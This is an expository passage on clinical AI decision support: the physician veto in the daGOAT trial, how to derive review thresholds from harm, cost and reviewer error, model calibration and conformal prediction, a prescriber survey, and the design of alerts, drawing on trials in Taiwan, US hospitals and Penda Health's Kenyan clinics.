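Treatment recommendations seldom have a confirmatory test, so a doctor's veto may be the only check. Researchers in Tianjin, China, tried this with *daGOAT*, a model that forecasts severe acute graft-versus-host disease, in which immune cells from a transplant donor attack the patient's body. *Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation* (2022) describes how the model calculates a patient's risk over the next 14 days:

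risk score = contribution of facts known around the time of the transplant + contributions of all measurements from the last 14 days

The model recalculates the score as new results arrive. Because the score is a sum of contributions, a doctor could in principle list what produced it. However, *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* (Chen and Gale, 2026) reports that the model followed more than 140 changing variables in the trial. Over 14 days that could mean nearly 2,000 contributions, which no doctor could check on a ward round. The list would also not explain why a particular measurement on a particular day should matter.

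The score determined the prescription of ruxolitinib, which dampens the immune response. BiotechHunter's *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients*, a copy of the trial's registration, gives the dose for moderate risk as 2.5 milligrams twice a day until at least day 60 after the transplant, ending after day 100. Patients at low risk received only the usual prevention. Physicians could change or decline each prescription. Chen and Gale report that most physicians and patients agreed to let the AI prescribe.

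High agreement could mean that the physicians examined each prescription and found it sound, or that they stopped examining them. The trial took place at one hospital, and the registry copy on Syfrah shows that it was neither randomized nor masked. Even a low rate of severe disease could not show whether the model's choice of patients had helped, because the drug alone or better care might have had the same effect. The trial is therefore evidence that doctors will accept this arrangement, but much weaker evidence that patients benefit from it.

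Members of the same team have since described two versions of the veto. *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prescription that takes effect by default if the physician reviews it and does not veto it. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the physician must submit, change or void with a click. The version with the click is at A2 on Liu's scale, while the default version is closer to A3 because software cannot detect whether a doctor who has not vetoed a prescription approves of it or has not looked at it.

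Zhang and colleagues also asked 2,708 Chinese physicians where AI prescribing should begin. Most (74%) chose settings with standard treatment guidelines, while 44% chose decisions that involve many variables. When asked what would make a model explainable, 47% said it must give its reasoning when it disagrees with them. These answers fit a cautious rule under which a hospital might let prescriptions within guidelines take effect by default but require a doctor's signature for any departure. Doctors would then have to sign most of the important prescriptions from a model like daGOAT, which is designed to weigh more variables than a doctor can.

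## Setting the threshold for review

Clinicians who review a model's recommendations will stop some wrong ones, but reviewing takes time, and they will also reject some that were right. The *review threshold* is the estimated chance of error above which somebody must review a recommendation before anyone acts on it. A hospital can calculate this threshold from five quantities, though most of them are hard to measure.

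### Deriving the threshold

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the recommendation is wrong | Varies |
| H | Harm of acting on a wrong recommendation | 10 |
| B | Benefit lost by rejecting a right one | 2 |
| c | Cost of one review | 0.1 |
| d | Share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops | 0.83 |
| f | Share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects | 0.29 |

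H, B and c must be in the same unit, but only their ratios affect the result. In this example, acting on a wrong recommendation is five times as bad as losing a right one, and a hundred times as bad as spending the time on a review.

If the hospital acts without review, it loses H whenever the recommendation is wrong:

expected loss without review = qH

With review, it always pays c. It also suffers the harm of the errors that the reviewer misses and loses the benefit of the right recommendations that the reviewer rejects:

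expected loss with review = c + q(1 − d)H + (1 − q)fB

Review is worthwhile when it has the smaller expected loss. Collecting the terms in q gives:

q > (c + fB) / (dH + fB)

With the example values, the threshold is 0.68 divided by 8.88, or about 7.7%. If the reviewer rejected only 5% of correct recommendations instead of 29%, the threshold would fall to about 2.4%.

Better reviewers therefore justify more review, because they are less likely to reject correct recommendations. This reviewer has a 29% chance of rejecting each correct recommendation, which deprives the patient of its benefit. The average loss per correct recommendation reviewed is 0.58, almost six times the value placed on the reviewer's time. When false rejections are rare, review is safe enough to use even on recommendations that are probably correct.

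Simpler rules leave out errors introduced by the reviewer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a threshold from the cost of review, the loss from an error and the error rate that remains after review, and notes that in practice one may also have to count the errors a reviewer introduces. Ignoring these errors in the medical example, by setting f to zero, would lower the threshold to 1.2%, and the hospital would review many recommendations for which review does more harm than good.

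### How good the reviewer has to be

The values of d and f come from one simulation, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote the unsafe advice themselves and made the doses extreme. Doctors would probably stop fewer errors if the errors were subtler.

A hospital can also reject a recommendation outright, or never show it, at an expected loss of (1 − q)B. This is better than review once q exceeds a second, higher limit:

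q > ((1 − f)B − c) / ((1 − d)H + (1 − f)B)

The table keeps H, B and c the same and changes only the reviewer.

| Reviewer | d | f | Review above | Reject outright above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the simulation | 83% | 29% | 7.7% | 42% |
| Fewer false rejections | 83% | 5% | 2.4% | 50% |
| Misses more errors | 50% | 29% | 12% | 21% |
| Can barely tell right from wrong | 30% | 29% | Never | 17% |

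In the last row, review is never the best choice. The hospital does better by following recommendations with a chance of error below 17% and rejecting the rest. A doctor reviewing the heart-tracing model's flags may be close to this situation. The formula can also be used for a confirmatory test instead of a reviewer. If a test cost five times as much as a review but stopped 95% of wrong recommendations and only 2% of right ones, it would be worthwhile when the chance of error was above 5.7%.

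*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives a useful check for cases where all errors matter equally. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases sent for review. In the paper's test, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time. As models improve, fewer reviewers will meet this standard.

### Different harms, different thresholds

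The threshold also depends on how much harm a wrong recommendation could do. For a drug that could kill the patient, raising H from 10 to 50 lowers the threshold from 7.7% to 1.6%. For a treatment that doctors can easily reverse, setting H to 1 raises the threshold to 48%. A hospital that applies one threshold to every recommendation will review too many harmless ones and too few dangerous ones.

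Even a single model may need two review thresholds, one for each kind of prediction. Yu and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts when river water is too warm for salmon. They assumed that missing a dangerous day is as bad as doing 100 reviews, and a false alarm as bad as doing three. If the reviewer is always right, a "safe" prediction is then worth checking when its chance of error exceeds 1%, and a "dangerous" prediction when it exceeds 33%. Likewise, if missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test, a radiologist should check a "normal" scan result at a much lower chance of error than a "suspicious" one.

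### When staff can review only so many cases

The formula assumes that a reviewer is always available. Suppose instead that the model makes 200 recommendations a day and staff can review only 20. The gain from each review is the difference between the two expected losses, q(dH + fB) − (c + fB).

| Recommendations | Number | Chance of error | Harm if wrong | Gain per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
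| Dangerous drug | 10 | 5% | 50 | 1.42 |
| Ordinary drug, very uncertain | 10 | 20% | 10 | 1.10 |
| Ordinary drug, fairly uncertain | 20 | 10% | 10 | 0.21 |
| Ordinary drug, fairly certain | 160 | 3% | 10 | −0.41 |

If staff review the recommendations with the highest chance of error, they never reach the dangerous drug, and the total gain is 13. Starting with the highest gain per review raises the total to 25. Yu and colleagues prove that ranking by expected gain makes the best use of a fixed number of reviews, and that each further review adds no more than the one before. In this example, doubling the number of reviews to 40 would add only about 4.

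The shortage also raises the threshold in practice. For ordinary drugs, staff now skip recommendations with a 10% chance of error, although these are worth reviewing under the formula. The hospital should know what it misses as a result, and some research reports state this explicitly. *Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures* considers check-ups in Akita, Japan, where a typical group of 800 older people includes roughly 230 with mild cognitive impairment. Towns there can provide 300 to 350 full assessments per round. A threshold that produces about 310 referrals would find 137 of the cases and miss 90. Missing only 24 would take about 600 referrals and 200 hours of staff time. The study accepts the higher number of misses only if the towns repeat the check-ups every year.

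The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto shows clinicians the trade-off between the number of alerts and the number of patients found before they choose a threshold. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical project with 930 patients over ten months. One threshold produces 494 alerts and finds 154 of the 205 patients who have the outcome. A stricter one produces 72 alerts and finds 39 of them. If each alert leads to a consultation with a scarce specialist, the team may prefer the stricter threshold. If the patient's own doctors screen the alerts first, the team may accept more alerts, though that mostly moves the work to those doctors.

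Busy reviewers may also review less well. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a queue in which time spent on one review delays the rest. As delays become more harmful in the model, the threshold rises and reviewers spend less time on the cases they still check. Hurried reviewers presumably stop fewer errors, so values of d and f measured on a quiet day may be too favourable for a busy one. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes a routing system that tracks how much work a reviewer has already done and keeps the total within set limits.

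### When the model's confidence is wrong

A threshold of 7.7% is useful only if the hospital can tell which recommendations have a higher chance of error. Suppose a model gives 1,000 recommendations a 5% chance of error, so nobody reviews them, but 12% are wrong. The hospital then has 120 errors instead of the expected 50. Review would have stopped about 100 of them and rejected about 255 correct recommendations, for a net gain of 386 in the units of the example. A model that overstates the chance of error causes the opposite problem. If it gives 1,000 recommendations a 12% chance of error and only 4% are wrong, the hospital reviews them all and loses more than it gains, mainly by rejecting correct recommendations.

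Current language models are not calibrated well enough for thresholds this low, at least when they state their own confidence. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 the same 2,000 medical examination questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, the model rated its certainty from 0 to 100. To calculate the *expected calibration error*, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its share of right answers, and averaged the gaps.

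The average calibration gap ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to almost 13 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated, because it was overconfident. The gap varied even more between specialties, from 4 points for skin disease to 14 for social and preventive medicine. Newer models may do better, and results on examination questions may not hold for patients. But even the smallest average gap for any model is nearly as large as the 7.7% threshold, and a single correction for all specialties would still be badly wrong for some of them.

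A hospital can recalibrate a model by replacing its stated confidence with the error rate observed in similar past cases, but this sometimes increases the model's error. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026), a study of kidney disease models, reports that one standard recalibration method raised a model's average error from 3 points to 31, while another reduced it to 1.5.

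Calibration can fail even when a model still ranks patients well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a silent trial of Google's mammogram tool in which researchers had to reset the tool's thresholds. They had chosen the original thresholds using scans from around 2016, and the trial began at two London services in late 2023. The tool still separated cancers from normal scans about as well as before, but in the first two weeks it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two services, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The new thresholds lowered the tool's rates to 6.7% and 10%. The researchers wanted them within two percentage points of the human reader's, and the second service still missed that target by a wide margin.

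Equipment can cause a larger shift. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) examined a screening tool in Aberdeen. At the developer's preset threshold, the tool's recall rate was 48.3%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Local calibration reduced the rate to 13.0%, but it roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. The programme needed a separate threshold for each version of that software.

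In all of these examples, somebody eventually learns the right answer. The vasopressin model does not estimate the probability that a recommendation is wrong, and past records cannot supply that probability. A hospital therefore cannot calculate q for any of the model's recommendations, and any threshold for reviewing them would be a guess.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a way to express uncertainty without trusting the model's probabilities. It produces a set of possible answers that should contain the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* describes the method for coronary artery disease. It works with any model that outputs probabilities:

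1. The hospital collects past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whom the developer did not use to train the model. Suppose there are 999.
2. For each patient, software calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. It sorts the scores from low to high and finds the one that marks off the lowest 90%, in this case the 900th. Suppose it is 0.72.
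4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis that would score 0.72 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 28%.

If the model gives a new patient a 55% chance of pneumonia, 35% of heart failure and 10% of a clot in the lung, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. If it gives pneumonia 90%, the set contains only pneumonia. A hospital could then review each patient whose set has more than one diagnosis, or none.

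The method works because the score of a new patient from the same population is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores. The chance that it falls among the lowest 900 is therefore 90%, however poor the model is, although a poor model produces larger sets.

This guarantee is an average over all patients, so the error rate can be higher among the recommendations that are not reviewed. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 patients get a set with a single diagnosis. The method allows 100 of the 1,000 sets to omit the right diagnosis, and all 100 could be among those 600. One in six of the unreviewed recommendations would then be wrong, about twice the 7.7% threshold.

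The guarantee also depends on new patients resembling the old ones. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in how common each disease is can by itself break the guarantee. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 96% of patients with pneumonia and 60% of those with a clot, and five in six patients have pneumonia. The average is then 90%, the guaranteed rate. At a hospital where half the patients have pneumonia and half have a clot, the average falls to 78%, even though the model and the diseases are the same. A hospital that knows its own mix of diseases can reweight the past cases to match, but this does not help if the patients differ in other ways.

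Two studies show how far coverage can fall. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied a model for types of pancreatic cancer to a different group of patients. Four versions of the method aimed for 95% coverage and achieved between 78% and 85%, even though some corrected for the change in patients. Eniolade applied five kidney disease models from a hospital in India to 97 patients in Boston. Coverage fell from between 80% and 98% at the Indian hospital to between 21% and 25% in Boston, against a target of 90%.

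The kidney study was a deliberate stress test. Its dataset was small, the disease was much rarer in Boston, and seven of the 24 inputs were missing there and were filled in with Indian averages. The models could no longer tell sick patients from healthy ones. Whether the sets showed this failure depended on the model. One model gave a single answer for every Boston patient and was right for only 24% of them. A rule that referred patients to a doctor when the set was empty or contained several answers would have referred none of them. Another model gave an empty set for about 53% of the patients, so the rule would have referred those, but about half of its single answers for the others were wrong.

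The safest response is to check separately whether a patient is unlike the training data, and to send those patients for review whatever the model's confidence. Yu and colleagues do this by raising the estimated chance of error to at least 50% for any unfamiliar case. When they moved their river model to ten new locations, the check flagged every case. Reviewing every case was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten, but only assuming that reviewers were perfect and never ran out of time.

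### A survey of American prescribers

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 136 American prescribers about AI that would issue prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one. Three-quarters were physicians, and nearly all the others were nurse practitioners. Most respondents opposed the idea. Support was at most about 5% for any kind of new prescription. It was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for those with them.

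The researchers then described calibrated escalation, in which the system stops and sends a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set level. They asked respondents how far this affected their willingness to permit AI prescribing, and 67.4% chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without such a mechanism. This figure may include people who would refuse even with the mechanism, because the question had no separate answer for them. The low support elsewhere in the survey suggests that there were many such people.

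Respondents also compared a calibrated and an uncalibrated system with one that never escalates, on a scale from 1 (much worse for patient safety) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning about the same. The calibrated system scored 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06. If respondents took "uncalibrated" to mean that the system escalates the wrong cases, they considered such a system worse than no escalation. That view is defensible because clinicians may stop watching for errors they expect the system to catch. But some respondents may just have reacted to the word "uncalibrated".

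No single option for who should set the threshold won a majority. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies that represent several groups together received 59.5%, and the AI company received 5.3%.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

LaRocco and colleagues distinguish two reasons for low confidence. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for example because its training data contained few similar patients, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is real clinical ambiguity that more data cannot remove, as when several drugs are reasonable and the evidence favours none of them.

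The survey described one case of each kind without using these terms. About 60% of respondents said the two cases called for fundamentally different approaches to review, and 23% would have handled both the same way. The table shows what they wanted to see on the screen.

| Content of the screen | Several drugs are reasonable | Patient unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs with the model's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
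| The patient's data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues argue for hiding the recommendation when the model lacks the relevant information, because a clinician might follow it anyway. Respondents shifted toward this view, but it did not gain a majority. Some wanted to see both the data and the options.

The distinction also affects the threshold. When the model has learned too little about a type of case, its estimate of q is unreliable, so comparing it with 7.7% makes little sense and a person should decide. When the case is ambiguous, q may be accurate and high, but the reviewer cannot tell which drug is better either, so review prevents few errors. It is still worthwhile if it lets the patient choose, say, between a drug that causes nausea and one that requires weekly blood tests.

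A model may also have low confidence because information is missing, but supplying that information can raise its confidence more than its accuracy. When Yang and Wu gave Qwen a fact it had requested, it then made a diagnosis in 68% of cases, compared with 57% when they gave it a random fact. That difference was statistically uncertain, and the effect on correct diagnoses was even less clear.

The survey also asked who would be responsible if a patient had a serious drug reaction. Respondents blamed organisations more than individuals in every scenario. When the system escalated the case and the clinician agreed with it, respondents assigned slightly more responsibility to the clinician if the system had reported low confidence. The threshold therefore affects who is blamed as well as who does the work, since each escalated case gives a clinician a share of the responsibility.

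Most respondents worked in one university hospital system, and people with strong views on AI were probably more likely to answer. With 135 answers, sampling error alone gives the 67.4% figure a range of about 59% to 75%. The questions were hypothetical, and the researchers did not test whether clinicians would accept responsibility for an escalated case if they had too little time to review it.

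### Who should set the threshold

| Body | What it knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model's scores behave across many sites | Does not know local patients, equipment or staffing, and has a product to sell |
| Regulator | Which risks are unacceptable anywhere | Cannot adjust quickly to one hospital's patients or equipment |
| Hospital | Its own patients, reviewers and capacity | May raise the threshold to save staff time, and may have too few cases to check it |

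The developer has the most data and usually sets the initial threshold. The 48.3% recall rate in Aberdeen shows how badly that threshold can fit a particular programme. With some products, the hospital cannot change it. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial tools at their default thresholds because the scores and settings needed to adjust them were not available for both.

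A uniform threshold set by a regulator would stop hospitals from trading safety for staff time, but it would be wrong almost everywhere because H, B, c, d and f all vary between hospitals. In practice, the FDA tends to assess performance at a threshold the developer proposes. One clearance listed in RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* has an operating point of 0.3849. If a hospital moves the threshold, the accuracy figures in the clearance no longer describe the product as the hospital uses it.

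The hospital is the only one of the three that can measure how its own reviewers perform. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deployment-Specific Benefit and Harm in Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about a technical correction that helps some systems for searching clinical notes and harms others. He derived the threshold for using the correction mathematically, but nobody had tested it on any of the 55 published systems he examined, so each hospital would have to measure the effect itself. To confirm an error rate of 7.7% to within two percentage points, a hospital needs about 680 recommendations with known outcomes, so small hospitals would have to pool their data.

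The decision is probably best divided among the regulator, the developer and the hospital. The regulator would set a maximum error rate for recommendations that nobody reviews, with lower limits for more dangerous treatments. It could relax review gradually as evidence accumulates, as Utah does in its staged pilot of prescription renewals. The developer would have to supply calibrated scores, a threshold that hospitals can adjust, and accuracy figures for several settings. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after deployment, which would show when the threshold needs to change. The hospital would choose its threshold within the regulator's limit. The clinicians who do the reviews should take part in that choice, and the manager who pays for their time should not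 have the final say.

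## Designing the alert

After a hospital decides which recommendations need review, it has to bring them to a clinician's attention, usually through an on-screen alert. Randomised trials suggest that these alerts can affect how many patients die, possibly raising or lowering the number.

### Two trials with opposite results

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram. They randomly assigned 15,965 patients of 39 doctors in Taiwan to an alert group or a control group. Doctors received the model's report only for patients in the alert group, along with a warning if the score was above the 95th percentile for the wider population. About 10% of the hospital patients scored that high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died,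 compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.99).

The alert was completely unexplained, because a high risk of death from any cause does not tell a doctor what is wrong. Flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care, but the researchers could not establish how the alert reduced deaths. If the whole difference arose among the tenth of patients who were flagged, the alert prevented roughly seven deaths per 100 flagged patients, a remarkably large effect for an alert. Deaths from heart disease among flagged patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which explains only about a third of that reduction. The result needs repeating, particularly because several of the researchers may profit from the software. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, found no other randomised trial that reported a mortality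 benefit as its primary outcome.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up that appeared when a blood marker of kidney function rose quickly. The pop-up used a simple rule, not an AI model. Among 6,030 patients in six American hospitals, 21.3% of those with the alert got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of those without it. But in the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with the alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without it.

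There were 59 deaths with the alert and 33 without it. The researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, and adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58. But the death rate without the alert matched the rate at the same hospitals two years before the trial, so an unusually low death rate in the comparison group does not seem to explain the difference. Wilson and colleagues checked whether extra fluids, drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician alerted or the number of other alerts explained the deaths, and none did. They suggest that alerts may distract clinicians from more important care, or push them to act when no action is needed. The trial's safety analyses had pooled all the hospitals, which made harm in two small ones hard to notice.

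A hospital that only compares outcomes before and after introducing an alert may well overestimate its benefit. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts found better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials were less favourable. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, although kidney injury progressed less often.

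### Who receives it

In the Taiwanese trial, the warning went to the doctor responsible for the patient. The kidney alert went to everyone who could write orders, a median of seven clinicians per patient. Alerting more people makes it more likely that somebody sees the message during a shift change. But it also takes up more people's attention, and each may assume that another has dealt with it.

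An unexplained recommendation should probably go to one named clinician who can refuse it and order the next check, with a second person as backup. That clinician need not be a doctor. Wilson and colleagues excluded nurses and pharmacists, and later thought these staff might have benefited most from the alert. A pharmacist, for example, is well placed to question a drug that damages the kidneys.

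### Whether it interrupts work

An interruptive alert blocks the screen until the clinician deals with it. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) compared interruptive and non-interruptive alerts in American neurology clinics. Their model estimated each patient's chance of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days and flagged 596 of 7,732 visits. A pop-up appeared for about half of these, chosen at random. For the rest, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the full message opened if the clinician hovered over them.

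Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with the panel. The extra assessments may not have been needed. The average predicted risk was about 3.3%, which implies around 19 attempts among the 561 patients, but the records show none in either group. Prevention is unlikely to explain this, because clinicians assessed so few patients in the panel group. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk or the attempts are missing from the hospital's records.

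An alert that doesn't interrupt clinicians can still work if the decision can wait. ACC's *ALERT* (2026) describes a trial at 35 American hospitals in which clinicians received inbox messages about patients with serious heart valve disease, with advice on care. *Automated Alerts to Improve Timely Evaluation and Treatment of Valvular Heart Disease* reports that the trial included 765 clinicians and 1,905 patients. With the alerts, patients were 27% more likely to have a specialist team assess them, and their odds of a valve procedure were 40% higher, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AI-powered EHR alerts make a world of difference for cardiologists, heart patients*. Medtronic, which sells heart valves, and Tempus, which makes the alert software, paid for the trial. More procedures do not necessarily mean that patients live longer. Doctors could check the advice in these alerts against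 guidelines, an advantage that unexplained alerts lack.

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* proposes that alerts should interrupt more when the problem is more critical, and should take account of what else the clinician is doing. A large departure from practice is not critical in itself, and the alert can wait until the afternoon if the patient can safely wait that long.

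### Graded alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, combines both designs in a tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. While clinicians write their notes, the language model GPT-4o checks for mistakes and shows a green tick, a yellow bell that they may ignore, or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinician credited the tool with helping her spot a condition in a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

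*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over almost 40,000 visits. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had used it rated the notes from 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it.

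The ratings also show how well the colours indicated errors. The table gives the share of visits in which the raters found an error, by the last colour that the tool gave or would have given.

| Type of error | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |

For tests, the colour carried no information at all. Raters also found treatment errors in a third of the visits that ended green, so clinicians should not read the tick as approval. (The raters often disagreed with one another, which blurs all of these figures.)

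In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then reported patient outcomes from a randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. The adjusted figure is the better guide because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, but it does not establish a benefit.

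Notes were better in the group with the tool. For example, the odds that experts judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher. Since the earlier study also relied on notes, some of the errors it counted as avoided may have been gaps in the notes rather than in the care. A modest benefit to patients is still possible because treatment failure was rare, but a large one is unlikely.

### When it appears

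Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. Testing showed this was too late, because by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes and moves on.

If a check runs too early, the model generates comments on half-written notes. In one early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of an unfinished section, which produced another red alert. Speed also matters, so Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models and reduced the average wait to under three seconds. It added the green tick because clinicians had been pausing in case a warning was coming.

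In an emergency, saving a few minutes can justify showing an alert before the clinician has made a decision. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial with 43,234 patients in which a model checked heart tracings for signs of a major heart attack. The median time from arrival in the emergency department to reopening the blocked artery was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 without. For less urgent decisions, the hospital can preserve the clinician's independent opinion by holding the alert back until the clinician has recorded a decision, as the German breast screening software did.

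### What it contains when there are no reasons

An alert can give a clinician useful information even if nobody can explain the recommendation. The table shows what the alert could contain for two of the models discussed earlier.

| Content | Heart-tracing model | Vasopressin model |
|---|---|---|
| Action advised | Order a heart ultrasound | Start vasopressin now |
| Departure from practice | Most doctors would not scan a patient who seems well | The patient is on norepinephrine at 0.20, and doctors typically wait until 0.37 |
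| Record in similar patients | In two trials, 20% and 34% of the flagged patients who had a scan had the condition | No trial of the model, and no benefit from early treatment in VASSPR |
| Confidence | A probability, if the hospital has checked it against local scans | None, since the output is only "start" or "do not start" |
| Known failure conditions | Patients and equipment on which nobody has tested the model | No data on the source of infection or on antibiotics |
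| Next check | The ultrasound itself | No test can show whether to start now or wait |

The vasopressin column gives a doctor almost nothing to act on. A hospital can fill in this table before it builds any alert. If the last four rows are mostly empty, the hospital should not show the recommendation outside a trial.

The alert's track record is most useful as a count from the hospital's own patients, such as "9 of the last 40 flagged patients had the condition". A clinician who reads only "high risk" may assume a much higher figure. The recommended action and the next check belong at the top, with the rest a click away, because few people will read six lines during a ward round.

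Alerts seem to help more when they suggest a specific action. The kidney alert linked to a set of possible tests but gave no advice about the individual patient. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022) reports a later trial of alerts for more than 5,000 patients taking drugs that could harm their kidneys. With the alerts, clinicians stopped more of these drugs, and outcomes improved in a subgroup. A result is unlikely to help patients if it leads to no action. In a trial described in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a model assessed heart tracings from hospital inpatients. About 17% of patients had a heart ultrasound in both the AI group and the comparison group, and death rates were nearly the same.

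AI Consult adds a written rationale to each colour. This text may not describe how the model reached its output, so the alert should label it as information to check, not as the reason for the advice. *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) argues that if nobody could assess the factors behind a recommendation in a reasonable time, the software has in effect replaced the clinician's decision, whatever its maker calls it. This argument fits a treatment recommendation rather well, but it is too strong for a flag that leads to an ultrasound, because the scan shows whether the flag was right.

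### Whether an override needs a reason

Asking clinicians for a reason when they reject an alert slows down reflex refusals and lets the hospital learn why they disagree. Penda's software did not require a reason. Penda's managers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, but a high share could mean that clinicians had not seen the alerts, had not read them or had rejected them deliberately.

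Requiring a reason only for refusal makes refusing harder than agreeing. In the American trial of ECG alerts, only clinicians who did not order the ultrasound had to give a reason. That bias is tolerable when the AI recommends a safe scan, but it would encourage tired doctors to accept a treatment recommendation they cannot explain. A fairer rule would require a brief note either way, so that a doctor who accepts a recommendation that departs from usual care also records what they checked.

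Optional comments collect little information. Clinicians in the suicide-risk trial left 40 comments in 596 visits, and 32 of these only recorded whether the clinician had screened the patient and what they found. A short list of reasons, such as "already treated", "wrong data" and "patient declined", would be quick to use, and the answers would be easier to count. The list needs an "other" box, since the most valuable reason may be one nobody anticipated.

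### What happens if nobody responds

| Default | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| The alert lapses | Adds no work | A correct recommendation disappears unnoticed |
| The alert repeats | Catches people who were busy | Annoys those who have already decided |
| Another person receives it | Covers absence and shift changes | Needs someone with time and authority |
| The software acts | Causes no delay | Treats silence as consent |

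The kidney alert reappeared each time a clinician opened the patient's record, until the clinician agreed or disagreed with it. It was then hidden from that clinician for 48 hours. This pause seems sensible, as long as a marked change in the patient's condition can end it.

If a clinician doesn't respond to an alert recommending a treatment that departs from usual practice, usual care should continue. An unanswered alert about possible cancer or heart failure should go to a named colleague after a set time, perhaps an hour for a hospital patient who might deteriorate and a week for an outpatient scan. The software should act without a response only where doctors have approved the action in advance and can easily reverse it.

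### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to disregard even important alerts because there are so many. Most of the problem follows from arithmetic. If p is the share of assessments that precede a real problem, then:

alerts per assessment = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

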